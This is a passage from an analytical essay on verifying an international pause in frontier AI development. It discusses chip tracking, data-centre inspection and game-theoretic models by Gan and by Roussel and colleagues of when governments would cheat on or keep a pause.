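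Better methods would also weaken the treaty's limits. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to about one within two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues think ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them, so they reluctantly consider a research ban necessary. Home computers are a distant concern because communication delays and limited memory make large numbers of small chips work poorly together, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains.

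### What inspectors could see

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to check. Checking it is easier because one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and another, ASML, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and track them to their data centres.

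Chips already in use are harder to account for, as smuggling into China shows. Plan A involves tracking 98.5 percent of chips, according to an unsigned summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Roughly 20 million H100 equivalents were sold from 2022 to 2025, so the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000, about half of what xAI owned at the end of 2025. Many would probably be broken or scattered among small owners, but if one government held most of them, it would have enough for a very large project.

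Large sites are hard to hide because they need a lot of space and power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Under their assumptions about chip efficiency, 1,000 H100s could do about 1 percent of the calculations behind xAI's Grok 4 in two months, and 10,000 could do 10 percent. So inspectors would probably find the larger site in the table but might miss the smaller one.

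Inspectors would also have to check what the chips in declared data centres are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone could reliably distinguish training from permitted work if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors. They suggest that operators record their chips' work and that inspectors rerun some of it to check the records. If the records account for nearly all the available computing time, too little is left for a large secret training run. But the reruns need a data centre that both countries trust with their secrets, which would be hard to set up. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still run models for customers but the groups can't efficiently train one together.

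Interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers could reveal research that leaves little trace in a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so governments could keep in touch with many of them. These methods would become less useful if AI systems took over more of the research.

Even together, these methods would probably miss some small sites and many new ideas. They would also work less well against a government that keeps its police away from a secret project, since foreign inspectors rely partly on local authorities to find undeclared chips. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for nearly 20 years under similar protection, although its laboratories used far less electricity than a large data centre.

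Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of development. Scher and colleagues expect it will take two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report their own use even when a capable government tries to interfere.

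### When a whole country resumes in secret

Gan considers a much larger violation, in which a country secretly restarts its full AI programme. In this scenario, two countries have agreed to a 36-month pause, and the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If the follower resumes as soon as the pause begins, the leader has a response window of 12 months to find out and restart before it loses first place.

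Gan gives each country the same payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If the leader discovers the violation in time, which happens with probability p, it restarts development and both countries are in a race. A country that cheats can expect 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), while one that complies gets 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. With a 12-month window, inspections can reach this probability even if they would take 31 months on average to discover a violation.

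Deterring a country from cheating is much easier than making sure cheating fails. At the 32 percent threshold, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so deterrence depends on the other government judging its interests as Gan assumes. If it valued winning a little more, it might go ahead and would probably succeed. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

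Neither country in the example would pay for that much. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would discover a violation, in discoveries per month. The probability of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and each values the pause 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Even at that limit, a secret advance at the start of the pause has about a 51 percent chance of success. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

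The window shrinks because both countries keep adding compute during the pause. A follower that resumes later has the same gap to close but more chips to close it with. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

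That date is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower depends less on diffusion (61 percent of its progress instead of 81) | 8.0 |
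| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on diffusion | Never works |
| The agreement commits both countries to the same safety research | 25.5 |

Gan also assumes the payoffs. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. He values control over AI at four times as much as a country's other interests in surviving, and admits that no evidence supports either value. When he uses the risks from his own development scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

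Being overtaken may also matter less than the game assumes, because a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still reach Gan's final milestone first. The payoffs make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it to gain a military advantage before its rival caught up.

The month when cooperation fails is therefore little more than an illustration, but the reason the window shrinks is convincing. The shrinking window is a problem for Plan A, whose pause is meant to last five years. The most direct remedy is to limit the growth of compute, so Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China cap yearly chip production. They add that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they don't propose this because it would also take away useful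 and fairly safe AI. Plan A keeps the chips too, but it would place each country's newest computers on territory that the other can reach, so a country that broke the agreement could lose them.

### When would governments prefer a halt?

Gan assumes that each country would like to cheat if it could get away with it. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a government that sufficiently fears losing control of superintelligence would prefer to pause. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, in which case both countries suffer a loss of C.

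Take two equally capable countries, with W at 1, so that the loser gets nothing. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice. In the model's first example, where racing gives a large advantage, a country that races alone raises its chance to about 82 percent. It still prefers to pause with its rival if

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) ≤ 0.5

which holds when C is at least about 1.6. In other words, losing control has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that level, both countries race. Above it, each will pause if it expects the other to do so, but each will also race if it expects a race. Only when C reaches about 8.9 would a country pause whatever its rival did.

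Trust is therefore most useful between those two levels, where verification could persuade each country that the other has stopped. A smaller winner's advantage also helps, because it reduces the lower threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8 if W is 0.7.

Countries find it harder to agree on a pause when one is ahead. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.4. The follower won't join until C reaches about 2.8, because racing improves its chances more than the leader's. A government that is behind may need to fear AI much more than its rival does before it agrees to pause.

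Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any government rates the danger above the model's thresholds. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

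A more basic problem is that, in the model, one country still wins and gets safe superintelligence even if both pause. Pausing slows a country down but doesn't take away its chance of winning. A long halt would require governments to give up much more. The model also lets each country choose only once and doesn't include secret violations.

In Gan's model, fear of catastrophe can undermine a pause by making the leader too afraid to resume development, which removes the threat that deters the follower from cheating. In Roussel and colleagues' model, enough fear makes the follower unwilling to race as well, so the pause needs no threat. An agreement would be most vulnerable if only one government were that afraid, because the other could continue development in secret and expect no response even if inspectors discovered it.
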